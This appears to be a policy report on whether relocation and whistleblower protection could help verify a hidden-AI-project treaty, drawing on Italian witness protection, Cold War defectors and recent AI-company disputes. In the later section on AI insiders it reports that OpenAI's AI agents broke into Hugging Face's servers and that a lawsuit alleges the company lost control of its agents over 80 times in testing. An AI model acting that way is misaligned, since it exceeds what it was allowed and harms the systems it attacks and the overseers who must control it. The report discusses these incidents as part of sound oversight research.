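The boundary is often unclear. The Commissione parlamentare antimafia found that many witnesses had long dealt with the mafia, mostly through their businesses. Some business owners pay for protection out of fear, while others also get contracts or help with banks in return. Engineers on a banned AI project could be in a similar position. They might have joined before they knew the project was illegal, then stayed for months and accepted a bonus. A program that protected only people who had done nothing wrong would exclude some of its best sources.

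| | Collaborators | Witnesses of justice |
|---|---|---|
| Protected at the end of 2022 | 891 | 57 |
| Protected at the end of 2023 | 793 | 55 |
| Protected at the end of 2024 | 707 | 54 |
| Provisional admissions, 2022–2024 | 174 | 17 |
| Relatives protected at the end of 2024 | 2,134 | 195 |
| Spending in 2024, including relatives | €52.3 million | €5.4 million |

The number of collaborators is falling because more people are leaving. Provisional admissions rose from 50 in 2023 to 71 in 2024, but the commission ended protection for 207 collaborators in 2024, up from 152 the year before.

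There are about ten new collaborators for every new witness. Witnesses have no sentence to reduce, so this ratio could mean that relocation attracts few people without leniency. That would be discouraging for AI, where most potential reporters have committed no crime.

But the figures don't prove it. Many innocent people who testify against the mafia never enter the program because ordinary police protection is enough for them. Others know too little to be in serious danger. Nobody has counted how many innocent people could have given important evidence, or how many of those kept quiet even though the state would have protected them. Without those numbers, researchers can't tell how well relocation works for innocent people.

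At the end of 2024, 23 witnesses were living under protection in their home areas, which Italy allows only for witnesses. If the total of 54 includes them, as it appears to, more than four in ten had not relocated. Some may have wanted to keep their businesses, and the authorities may have judged others safe enough to stay. Either way, relocation isn't always the best response to a serious threat.

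Staying also has drawbacks. The Ministero dell'interno reports that many of the business owners who stayed are in financial trouble, in places where the mafia still has a strong influence. The state has had to give some of them extra payments. An engineer who reported an employer and stayed in the same city might be physically safe but find that nobody in the industry would hire her.

### Life under protection

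Witnesses receive more help than collaborators. Their lump sum on leaving can equal ten years' allowance, compared with five for collaborators. They can also apply for compensation for lost earnings, ask the state to buy the home they left behind, and get a job in the public administration. In 2024 the state spent about €99,000 per witness and €72,000 per collaborator, including their relatives. Those sums include rent, allowances and medical bills, but not the salaries of police guards.

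Even so, witnesses have complained for years that the state has let them down. L'Indipendente's *Abbandonati dallo Stato dopo aver denunciato la mafia* (2026) reports an appeal by people who lost their careers when they went into hiding. Many are now growing old with gaps in their pension contributions. In December 2025 parliament approved a motion committing the government to fix this, but the witnesses said in May 2026 that nothing had changed. One complained that there are too few witnesses to matter in an election. L'Indipendente puts their number at 150, almost three times the official figure, perhaps because it includes people who have left the program.

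The law has also been slow to take full effect. At the end of 2024, almost seven years after parliament passed it, the ministry was still working on rules for financial support, return to work and the care of children.

Few protected people find jobs. In 2024 the program recorded 14 collaborators and 41 relatives who had found work, though some of the others were already employed, in prison or too young to work. By the end of that year, the public administration had hired 29 witnesses under the special rules for them.

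The protection service's psychologists report that anxiety, depression and difficulty adjusting are the most common problems they see. The first months away from home are usually the hardest. Children can suffer badly from losing their friends and familiar surroundings, and some speak mainly a local dialect that sets them apart. The psychologists see only people who ask for help or are referred to them, so their reports don't show how common these problems are among everyone in the program. Some people also had mental illnesses before they entered it.

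The parliamentary committee heard from 17 witnesses and 22 collaborators and relatives of collaborators. Many described serious failures by the officials responsible for them. The committee warned that protection should not come to feel like an intolerable result of a choice people regret. The Ministero dell'interno replies that only a few protected people attract a lot of media attention, and that their small number confirms the system generally works. But protected people take some risk if they complain publicly, so the small number of public complaints is weak evidence that the others are satisfied.

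Moving doesn't guarantee safety either. The committee describes a witness against the 'Ndrangheta who narrowly survived an attack after staying away from his hometown for fifteen years. In another case, a collaborator's brother was murdered in the secret location where he lived, and investigators suspected members of the clan that the collaborator had accused. The committee blames some of the danger on poor coordination between prosecutors and the protection authorities. Two attacks among thousands of protected people don't show the overall risk, but potential reporters are likely to remember them.

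These accounts probably matter more for recruitment than the number of people in the program. An engineer thinking about reporting could read that people who trusted the Italian state were still asking for pensions decades later. A relocation program for people who report on AI would have very few participants, so they would have even less political influence than Italy's collaborators. The program would be more credible if the authority put enough money for housing, lost income and retirement into a protected fund before anyone reported.

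### False testimony

A collaborator who invents a crime may receive a shorter sentence and a monthly allowance, and may also get rid of a rival. Italy had seen the danger of false testimony before the 1991 law. In 1983 the police arrested Enzo Tortora, a popular television presenter, after several Camorra members who had turned informer accused him of drug trafficking. A court convicted him in 1985, and an appeals court cleared him a year later.

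In 1985 the parliamentary committee wrote that an accomplice's accusations should count as evidence only if other evidence supported them. Courts had already stated this principle several times. Italy's code of criminal procedure now requires judges to weigh such statements together with other evidence that confirms their reliability.

This rule reduces the danger but has not removed it. In the 1990s a collaborator, Vincenzo Scarantino, falsely confessed to taking part in the 1992 bombing that killed the judge Paolo Borsellino. Relying heavily on his story, courts sentenced several innocent men to life in prison. The truth came out after another mafia member, Gaspare Spatuzza, started collaborating in 2008 and said that he had stolen the car used in the attack. A court cleared the men in 2017.

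Nobody knows how often collaborators lie. Acquittals don't measure it, because a court may acquit for lack of evidence even when the collaborator told the truth. Acconcia and colleagues deliberately leave false accusations out of their model. Their prosecution figures can't be used to tell true testimony from false, although their murder figures don't have this problem.

Judges treat innocent witnesses differently and can convict on their word alone, provided they examine it carefully. But relocation and financial support give witnesses something to gain too. The committee mentions business owners close to bankruptcy, who might testify because the program can suspend their debt deadlines. The 2018 law therefore requires stronger signs of reliability than before. Officials look at whether the account is spontaneous, consistent, logical and specific, but they can offer protection without outside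 proof.

Reports about AI should often be easier to check than mafia testimony. A mafia trial may depend on what two men said to each other years earlier, whereas inspectors can visit a datacenter that has been reported as undeclared. Reports about past conversations or small research projects would be much harder to check. The Italian cases also show the risk of relying on several people who tell the same story, since they may have copied it from one another or from investigators' questions.

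Italy already offers the kind of temporary safety that an engineer would need while inspectors checked her report. In urgent cases, the commission can grant provisional protection at its next meeting, and local authorities can house the family until then. The protection lapses after 180 days unless prosecutors have submitted a full proposal and the commission has reached a decision. But the ministry's psychologists found that people suffer most during this early period, when they live in temporary housing without knowing whether they can stay. The psychologists recommend keeping the period as short as possible.

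## State insiders: what defections and defector rewards show

The Italian state protects its collaborators from a criminal organization, but someone who reports a secret government project needs protection from the state itself, which controls the police, the courts and the border. The closest precedents are defectors, people who leave a state's service or territory and give information to another state or an international body.

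The evidence on defectors is weaker than the evidence on fraud or the mafia. It consists of individual cases and the programs' own records. No controlled study compares people who were offered safety with similar people who were not. We also hear mostly about defections that succeeded. Officials who were caught trying to leave, or who considered leaving and stayed, seldom appear in the record. The cases can show how insiders get out and what they can prove, but not what share of insiders an offer would persuade.

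### A reward the pilot had never heard of

In April 1953, near the end of the Korean War, the American commander Mark Clark offered $100,000 to the first pilot who delivered a working MiG-15, a Soviet-built fighter that the United States wanted to test. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Story of the MiG-15bis on Display*, no pilot had accepted the offer, known as Operation Moolah, by the truce in July.

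That September a 21-year-old North Korean lieutenant, No Kum-Sok, landed a MiG-15 near Seoul. He had decided to escape long before and learned of the reward only after he landed, so the offer did not prompt his escape. Kadena Air Base's *The MiG 15 and the Kadena Connection* reports that the Air Force had not set aside any money for the reward and had to find the sum quickly.

*The US Failed to Capture a MiG-15* (2026) attributes the lack of response to the pilots being based in Manchuria, in northeastern China, where they never saw the leaflets advertising the reward. According to a caption by the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, the leaflets did fall on MiG bases, but No had not seen one. Few pilots may have known about the reward, so Operation Moolah is not evidence that money fails to tempt them. It does show how easily a later observer could credit an offer with a defection it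 did not cause.

### Open arms in Vietnam

The largest program for defectors was Chieu Hoi ("open arms"), which South Vietnam began in 1963 with American support. It offered amnesty to the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, and to North Vietnamese soldiers. Defectors, called ralliers, received food, shelter, some job training and six months' exemption from military service. Koch (1973), who had worked on the program, counts more than 194,000 ralliers in *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971*, a study for the research organization RAND.

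Most ralliers left for personal reasons such as hunger, exhaustion, fear of dying in battle or worry about their families. Koch draws here on *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale* (Carrier and Thomson, 1966), which used interviews with former Viet Cong and the records of over a thousand ralliers. Few ralliers had changed their political views, and some still expected the Viet Cong to win. A safe place to go seems to have mattered most to people who already wanted to leave.

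Confidence in the host government also appears to have mattered. Defections fell from about 1,700 a month in May 1963, when a political crisis began, to fewer than 100 a month by November, when a coup overthrew the president. Koch points out that the program had probably also run through an initial group of people who were only waiting for a promise of good treatment. But later periods of political uncertainty brought declines too.

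The program attracted very few North Vietnamese. Koch's figures for 1969, its most successful year, allow a rough comparison of the two forces. She gives an estimated strength of 140,000 for the Viet Cong and 240,000 for both forces together, which leaves about 100,000 North Vietnamese:

Viet Cong fighters: 28,037 ÷ 140,000 ≈ 20%

North Vietnamese soldiers: 368 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.4%

Viet Cong fighters were about 50 times as likely to defect as North Vietnamese soldiers. Family may be one reason, since a southerner who defected could often go home to his, while a northerner might never see his again. But the northern army was also more disciplined, and its men had fewer local contacts who could help them surrender. The gap is still a concern for relocation programs, because most officials in a secret AI project would risk the same separation from their families as the northerners.

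Leaving was also dangerous for southerners. The Viet Cong treated rallying as a crime punishable by death. In late 1968 they entered a village near Can Tho at night and killed the whole family of a rallier who had guided allied troops.

### Senior people and inflated counts

Few senior members of the Viet Cong accepted the offer. Many had risen from poor families and would lose their status by leaving. In 1967 the South Vietnamese government tried to attract them by promising defectors careers that matched their experience. But the promise was largely an American idea, and South Vietnamese officials did not want to give good jobs to former enemies. Robert Komer, who had run the American side of the effort, later described the results as "almost nil". By the end of 1971 no defector had taken the examination that would have let former Viet Cong officers join the South Vietnamese army at a suitable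 rank.

The head of an AI laboratory would similarly worry about whether anyone would let a former member of a hostile state's project work on anything important again. A safe apartment and a monthly allowance might satisfy a frightened technician, but they would not settle that worry for a leading scientist.

The number of ralliers also overstates the number of real defectors. In its first two years the program counted over 16,000 ralliers, but American advisers thought only 8,000 to 10,000 were genuine. Some ralliers returned to their villages, where the Viet Cong could force them to serve again, and then rallied a second time. In 1969 the government found that some of those counted were refugees or laborers.

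Payments to third parties made this worse. From 1967 the government paid people who persuaded a member of the Viet Cong to defect, from 3,000 piastres for a guerrilla to 250,000 for a regional commander. In the first half of 1969, officials credited three-quarters of all defections to this scheme. But staff at the reception centers were finding people who had already decided to defect, naming someone as the persuader and splitting the money. The government ended the scheme that summer. Koch reports a general view that it had cost a lot without substantially increasing defections.

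Rewards for weapons had a much better reputation. Ralliers handed in about 25,000 weapons between 1967 and 1970. In 1969, the payments came to roughly $150,000, while the whole program cost $28.5 million. Money for defectors is easier to spend well when it depends on something officials can check. They can inspect a rifle, but they can only guess who persuaded a man to defect.

### Larger rewards for North Koreans

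South Korea pays defectors from the North for useful intelligence. In March 2017 its government proposed raising the maximum payment to 1 billion won, then about $860,000, according to DW. That was four times the existing limit, which had not changed in 20 years. VOA reported that the aim was to persuade more members of the North Korean elite to defect.

Arrivals hardly changed afterwards, going from 1,127 people in 2017 to 1,137 in 2018. The total since 1948 was 33,022 in June 2019 and 34,078 in December 2023, according to *Settlement Support for North Korean Defectors*, from South Korea's Ministry of Unification. Only 1,056 people arrived in those four and a half years, or about 235 a year.

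We can't tell from these totals whether the larger reward attracted officials with secrets. Most people who leave North Korea are ordinary citizens who could never have qualified for 1 billion won, and ten extra officials would not be noticeable among a thousand arrivals. The later collapse is easier to interpret. North Korea closed its border in January 2020 because of the pandemic, and arrivals fell sharply because people couldn't get out, even though the South still offered citizenship, housing support and rewards.

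### The scientists who exposed Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons program is probably the best historical parallel to a hidden AI project. The Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty did not provide for inspections, and much of the secret work took place in laboratories that looked civilian. Western governments suspected a violation but did not know how large it was.

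Vladimir Pasechnik directed one of these laboratories, in Leningrad. In October 1989, while in Paris to buy equipment, he contacted the British embassy and asked to defect. The journalist David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* that Pasechnik had first gone to the Canadian embassy, which turned him away. Pasechnik said the work had come to horrify him. There is no public evidence that Britain or anyone else had promised him a new home beforehand.

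Pasechnik described a program about ten times as large as Western intelligence had believed. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leadership, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited four sites, including his former institute. The Soviets had cleaned the laboratories and restricted what the visitors could see. The experts found no weapons, but they saw large fermenters and a chamber built for explosive tests, which made little sense in a civilian program. They left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth, though Soviet officials continued to deny his account.

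Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, was one of the officials who managed that deception. He was deputy head of the organization that ran the laboratories. According to his memoir, he believed that the United States had a secret program too until he visited American sites in December 1991 and saw that it didn't. He resigned soon afterwards, came under pressure from the security services, and left for the United States with his family in 1992. He appears to have arranged the move through an intermediary beforehand, so he is the clearest case here of someone who knew he would be welcome. But he had already turned against the program, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had made leaving much easier.

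American officials could check part of his account because Alibek had run an anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which became independent in 1991 and later let Americans in. They found a plant of the kind he had described. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet program had existed. But Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to Western inspectors, and some of Alibek's more alarming claims about them remain unconfirmed.

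These cases support the hope that one senior insider can reveal what satellites miss. They also show how long a treaty violation can last when no such insider comes forward. Thousands of people worked in the Soviet program, yet it ran for well over a decade after the treaty took effect before Pasechnik exposed its scale. Perhaps others would have come forward if they had been sure another country would accept them, but most could not travel to the West as Pasechnik did when he went to Paris on business.

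### Hussein Kamel and the documents on the farm

Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of the Iraqi dictator Saddam Hussein, had run Iraq's weapons programs. In August 1995, after a feud within the ruling family, he fled to Jordan with his brother, their wives and their children. He hoped to replace Saddam. Jordan's king gave him asylum when he arrived, but no promise of resettlement is known to have prompted him to leave.

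Kamel's departure led Iraq to disclose more than his testimony did. Iraq had admitted a month earlier that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. After he left, its leaders had to assume that he would tell the UN inspectors everything. Within two weeks they led the inspectors to a chicken farm with boxes holding more than half a million pages of documents, which they claimed Kamel had hidden. They also admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. A government that loses a senior insider may confess because it doesn't know what he has said, so even a defector with poor evidence can be useful.

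Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. American officials later cited his defection as evidence of the danger from Iraq but omitted this claim. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that he was largely right. His case shows that an authority can misuse a true report by believing only the parts that fit its expectations.

Kamel was unhappy in Jordan, where he found little political support. In February 1996 he accepted a promise of pardon and returned to Iraq, and members of his clan killed him within days. A relocation program can't stop a defector from going home, but it would have to help with the loneliness and loss of status that may push people to take that risk.

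### Curveball

Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, reached Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks, and that he had worked on them. The Germans shared his reports with the United States, where his code name was Curveball. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used his story at the UN to argue for military action against Iraq.

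Janabi had invented it. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that he was a fabricator, and he admitted lying in 2011. An asylum seeker has an obvious reason to make himself valuable to his hosts, but Janabi said he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein, so the wish for a new home may not have been his only motive, or even his main one.

Analysts could test one detail of his account. He said the trucks drove in and out of a building at a site he named, but satellite images showed a wall across their path. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put the wall there to mislead them. UN inspectors visited the site in February 2003 and found nothing to support his story, but the invasion began the next month.

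Janabi had worked at the site, so he could describe it and his colleagues accurately. Those details made him more convincing, but they weren't evidence that the trucks existed. In an AI case, an engineer might likewise draw an accurate plan of a real datacenter and invent an illegal training run inside it. The plan would show that he had been there, but confirming the violation would take evidence of the run itself, such as job logs, unusual power use or the chips' own records.

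### A few true reports among many false ones

A public offer of residence abroad would bring in more applications from people like Janabi, and from many who are mistaken. Portnoy (1971) raised this problem for arms control in *Arms Control Procedure*, and noted that a violator could also send false reports to try to overwhelm the inspectors.

He looked for guidance to the European Commission of Human Rights, which accepted complaints from individuals against governments. It had received over 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected about 95 percent without asking the government concerned for comments. Only 53, a little over 1 percent, survived the next stage. The rejected applications weren't necessarily untrue, since many complaints fail for legal reasons, but they show how much sorting a body may have to do when anyone can write to it.

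Suppose 1,000 people a year ask for relocation and say they know of a hidden AI project. Ten of them are telling the truth. An interviewer believes nine of those ten and a fifth of the other 990. The authority then asks for details of the violation that it can check independently. Six of the nine genuine reporters can provide them, and 2 percent of the remaining false reporters guess correctly.

| Stage | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
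|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After the interview | 9 | 198 | 4% |
| After checking details | 6 | 4 | 60% |

The interview achieves little because false reports outnumber true ones so heavily. The checkable details change the result because a false reporter is far less likely to get them right. In general:

odds after a test = odds before × (share of true reports that pass ÷ share of false reports that pass)

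The interview multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, and the details multiply them by about 33. If the authority sends inspectors to ten sites, it can expect to find a violation at six.

Now suppose that news of the program spreads and the number of false reports grows tenfold, while the number of genuine reporters stays at ten. The same tests would leave 6 true reports and about 40 false ones, so only 13 percent would be true. The authority would need a harder test, such as asking for the serial numbers of hidden chips. If only one false reporter in 1,000 could pass it, two false reports would remain. Perhaps five genuine reporters could pass, and about 70 percent of the remaining reports would then be true.

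These numbers are invented, but each harder test would also turn away some honest people. If the authority rejected someone without proof that they had lied, it could keep their report on file and look at it again if another source pointed to the same site.

The calculation also assumes that false reporters are guessing. A government that wanted to discredit the program could send an agent with accurate details of a harmless site, where inspectors would find no violation. A correct location should therefore be enough to justify an inspection, but permanent residence should require evidence of the violation itself.

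### Would scientists report their own government?

In the late 1950s, several researchers proposed policing nuclear disarmament by asking citizens to report treaty violations. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes looking for violations "in people, not in places", by questioning those who might know about them.

In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) proposed "inspection by the people", which would make reporting violations a legal duty and protect everyone who did so, if necessary by helping them move between countries. According to Portnoy, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested offices where a person could walk in with his family, give a statement and receive asylum. The recent AI proposals would offer something very close to this.

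The sociologist William Evan tested public support for the idea in March 1958 and published the results in Melman's book. Polling organizations in six countries asked people whether they would tell the local office of a worldwide inspection organization if someone in their own country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

| Country | People interviewed | Would report |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 200 | 83% |
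| United States | 1,610 | 80% |
| West Germany | 282 | 73% |
| France | 287 | 63% |
| India | 250 | 63% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 50% |

Scientists and engineers were more willing to report than others, at 84 percent compared with 69 percent. This is encouraging because they would be the most likely to recognize a violation, but there were only 51 of them across all six countries. In every country, people who worried more about a world war were also more willing to report. If the worry caused the willingness, growing alarm about AI could make insiders more willing to expose a secret project.

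Evan did not treat the answers as a forecast of behavior. He noted that the idea was new to most people, so their opinions might be weakly held. He thought an actual treaty could strengthen those opinions by giving reporting the force of law. Some samples were also unrepresentative. Forty-three percent of the Japanese respondents were college graduates, and the Indian sample included few women and covered only part of the country.

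Portnoy identified a more serious problem, which is that the question asked about "someone" making weapons, and we can't know how many people thought this might include their own government. Reporting the defense ministry to foreigners may feel like treason even to people who would consider it patriotic to turn in a criminal gang. The survey also didn't mention prison, exile or danger to relatives, so it measured something close to the moral value of reporting when the person who reports risks nothing.

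Evan had no data from the Soviet Union or its allies. Melman thought inspectors in such countries would have to rely almost entirely on their own work if citizens could not safely disagree with the government. Portnoy was more hopeful about Soviet scientists, but expected that most people would do nothing if their government's instructions conflicted with a treaty's. He also asked how anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informer's right to travel, against the will of a hostile government.

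### Passports and AI researchers

China has begun to restrict travel by people who work on AI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that the authorities were limiting foreign trips by founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. China had long applied such controls to researchers in sensitive fields and managers of state-owned companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies were asking top engineers to hand over their passports.

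Both accounts rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the informal limits affect. China's new border rules are better documented because the government announced them. They took effect on September 15, 2026, and allow the authorities to stop citizens who threaten national or industrial security from leaving, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that one ground is a suspected breach of export-control or technology-trade rules that might endanger industrial or technological security. An official could easily apply that wording to an engineer who planned to take server logs abroad.

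The informal limits seem aimed at foreign companies that recruit Chinese researchers, and there is no sign that officials had treaty inspectors in mind. But the limits would stop a potential reporter just as effectively. Some of the people who would know most about a secret Chinese project may already be unable to do what Pasechnik did, which was to take an ordinary business trip and then make a phone call.

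Other governments could do the same, and most already punish the disclosure of military secrets. Chinese law allows life imprisonment for passing state secrets to foreigners, and death in the gravest cases. American law allows the same penalties for some disclosures of defense information to a foreign government. An AI agreement could require its parties to exempt reports to the verification body from these laws. But a government that was cheating would have a strong incentive to claim that the exemption did not apply, perhaps on the grounds that the engineer had also revealed legitimate secrets.

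The accused government would probably call the report espionage, and the charge would sound plausible. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) notes that China and the United States each accuse the other of stealing AI technology. An engineer who arrived in California with a copy of a secret project's code would seem to confirm China's accusation, even if the code also proved a treaty violation. Resettling people in a country that isn't a leading competitor in AI would weaken the charge. So would requiring them to give their evidence only to the verification body, which would remove technical secrets before showing it to anyone else.

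### What relocation could change for state insiders

The simple model of reporting makes the importance of exit controls easier to see. In the earlier example, an engineer on a secret state project valued reporting at 100 and faced a loss of 300 if the state sent him to prison. With relocation his total loss was only 90, so he reported. But that assumed he was certain to get out. If s is his chance of escaping, and failure means prison, he reports only if

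90 × s + 300 × (1 − s) < 100

which requires a chance of escape above 95 percent. At 90 percent his expected loss is 111, and he stays silent. Making the new life abroad more comfortable would help a little. If better housing and work reduced the loss from relocation from 90 to 60, he would accept a chance of 84 percent. He still wouldn't go if the police caught one in four people who tried.

Someone with a much stronger motive would accept worse odds. If exposing the project were worth 200 to him, he would need only a 48 percent chance of escape. This may be why the known defectors so often had intense reasons to leave, such as horror at their work or a feud with the ruler. Offering relocation would lead people with weaker motives to defect too, but mainly where leaving is fairly safe.

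Pasechnik had to approach foreign embassies without knowing whether they would believe him. An established program could also fix this problem if every treaty member instructed its embassies to admit people with evidence of a violation and contact the verification body at once. An engineer on a short trip abroad would then not waste hours looking for help.

Relocation could not protect relatives who remained at home. A treaty could list threats against them as a violation, but outsiders would find it hard to prove why a brother had lost his job or a parent had been refused a passport. A government might also let engineers travel only if their children stayed behind. That would leave relocation mostly to people with few ties at home, who may not have the best information.

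The offer could lead governments to close their borders more tightly. That would make reporting harder, but it would also hurt the project, since researchers who can't attend conferences or visit suppliers lose useful contacts, and some talented people would refuse jobs that require them to surrender their passports. If the treaty required governments to let certain AI staff travel freely with their families, a sudden refusal would give inspectors a reason to look more closely. Melman had a similar idea for the mail, which inspectors would test by constantly posting letters to themselves. A refused passport wouldn't prove that a hidden project exists, however, because governments also restrict travel to protect legitimate secrets.

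The evidence therefore suggests that state insiders will report rarely and irregularly. Reports would be most likely when people can travel, when a government is losing the loyalty of its elite, or when a project's purpose shocks some of its staff. A credible offer would probably bring somewhat more reports from countries with open borders, but very few more from those that hold people's passports and families. Even one more report could matter a great deal, as Pasechnik's did. But a treaty that depended on getting one in time would be unsafe, because the Soviet program lasted for years even though thousands of people could have exposed it.

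## AI company insiders: what they risk and what relocation would change

An AI company can fire an engineer who speaks up, withhold shares she expected to receive and sue her for revealing secrets, but it can't imprison her or hold her family's passports. AI staff who have spoken up so far have mostly faced these job, financial and legal risks, and moving abroad would do little to reduce them.

### What happened to AI staff who spoke up

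Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or else lose shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that the promise would have barred even criticism based on public facts. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

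In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

The next month, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The agreements allegedly made employees give up any whistleblower award and ask permission before contacting the authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency, so in this case the whistleblowers could point to a specific violation, though it concerned employment contracts rather than the safety of the AI.

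Several later cases are disputes over dismissals. Elon Musk's company xAI fired Devin Kim in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says it fired him for demanding safeguards on its chatbot, Grok. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

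In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been in contact with METR, an outside evaluation group. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how, in July, its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

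Karl Koch and his co-authors (2026) write in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. They support AI whistleblowers and side with the researchers. OpenAI has given few details, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. But the dispute could make other employees more cautious, because they can't be sure which conversations with an evaluator are safe. Inspectors under an AI agreement would depend on similar conversations.

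Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, then wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were more focused on beating their rivals than on safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. He was due to testify in October to the New York City Council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

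These cases show that some AI staff will risk their jobs or a lot of money to raise concerns. They are weaker evidence of who would report a hidden breach, because none of these people exposed a secret training run. They also leave out staff who reported confidentially or kept quiet.

### Do staff trust the reporting channels?

A survey could reach some of the staff who have stayed silent. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It covers concerns staff could raise, the barriers to speaking up and the channels available. A few questions test knowledge that only insiders should have, to help filter out impostors.

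AIWI plans to publish a report based on answers from volunteers, who may worry more about safety than their colleagues do, or trust their employers less. The answers should therefore be more useful for identifying what keeps people quiet than for estimating how common each obstacle is.

Preliminary evidence comes from interviews that campaigners conducted in 2025. Many of the current and former staff they interviewed didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable asking about it, and another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. Subtle retaliation is a problem for any program, since an engineer who stops getting interesting work will struggle to prove that reporting was the reason.

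Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* identifies a conflict of interest at OpenAI, where the internal channel ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. Staff can instead use Psst, an independent platform that accepts concerns from AI workers in any country, according to Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global*. Even if such a platform keeps a message secure, an employer could still work out who knew the facts in it.

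### What the law protects

| Law | Status | What people can report | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic risks (some employees); violations of the law (all employees) | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force | Breaches of the AI Act | None required |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | US bill | Violations of the law and serious dangers from AI | None |
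| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | US bill | Smuggling of AI chips | 10–30% of fines |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) bars companies that train the largest AI models from retaliating against employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or their managers. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that the AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes control.

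LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that nobody knows exactly which employees this protection covers. The definition might include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection. However, every employee can report a violation of the law, including a large company's failure to follow its own published safety rules.

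The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it could be to apply these definitions. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who warned the government about the risk beforehand, and conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. The attack injured nobody, and she might have struggled to argue in advance that it could cause $1 billion in damage.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack, mainly under state unfair-competition and nuisance laws. *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed by the state's Attorney General, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide the details. Employees could supply them, but they would first have to work out whether each incident broke a law or was dangerous enough to report.

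Kim's lawsuit shows the same difficulty. According to Sanford Heisler's *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), his retaliation claims rest on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts. So Kim argues in the complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would break the law.

SB 53 makes a retaliation lawsuit easier to win. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, which many EU countries handle badly. The fine for retaliation is a much weaker deterrent, since it is at most $10,000 per violation, an amount that a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

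Before passing the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty for breaking its safety rules from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the conduct behind it is legal. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Another federal proposal, a bipartisan draft, could weaken state protections. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

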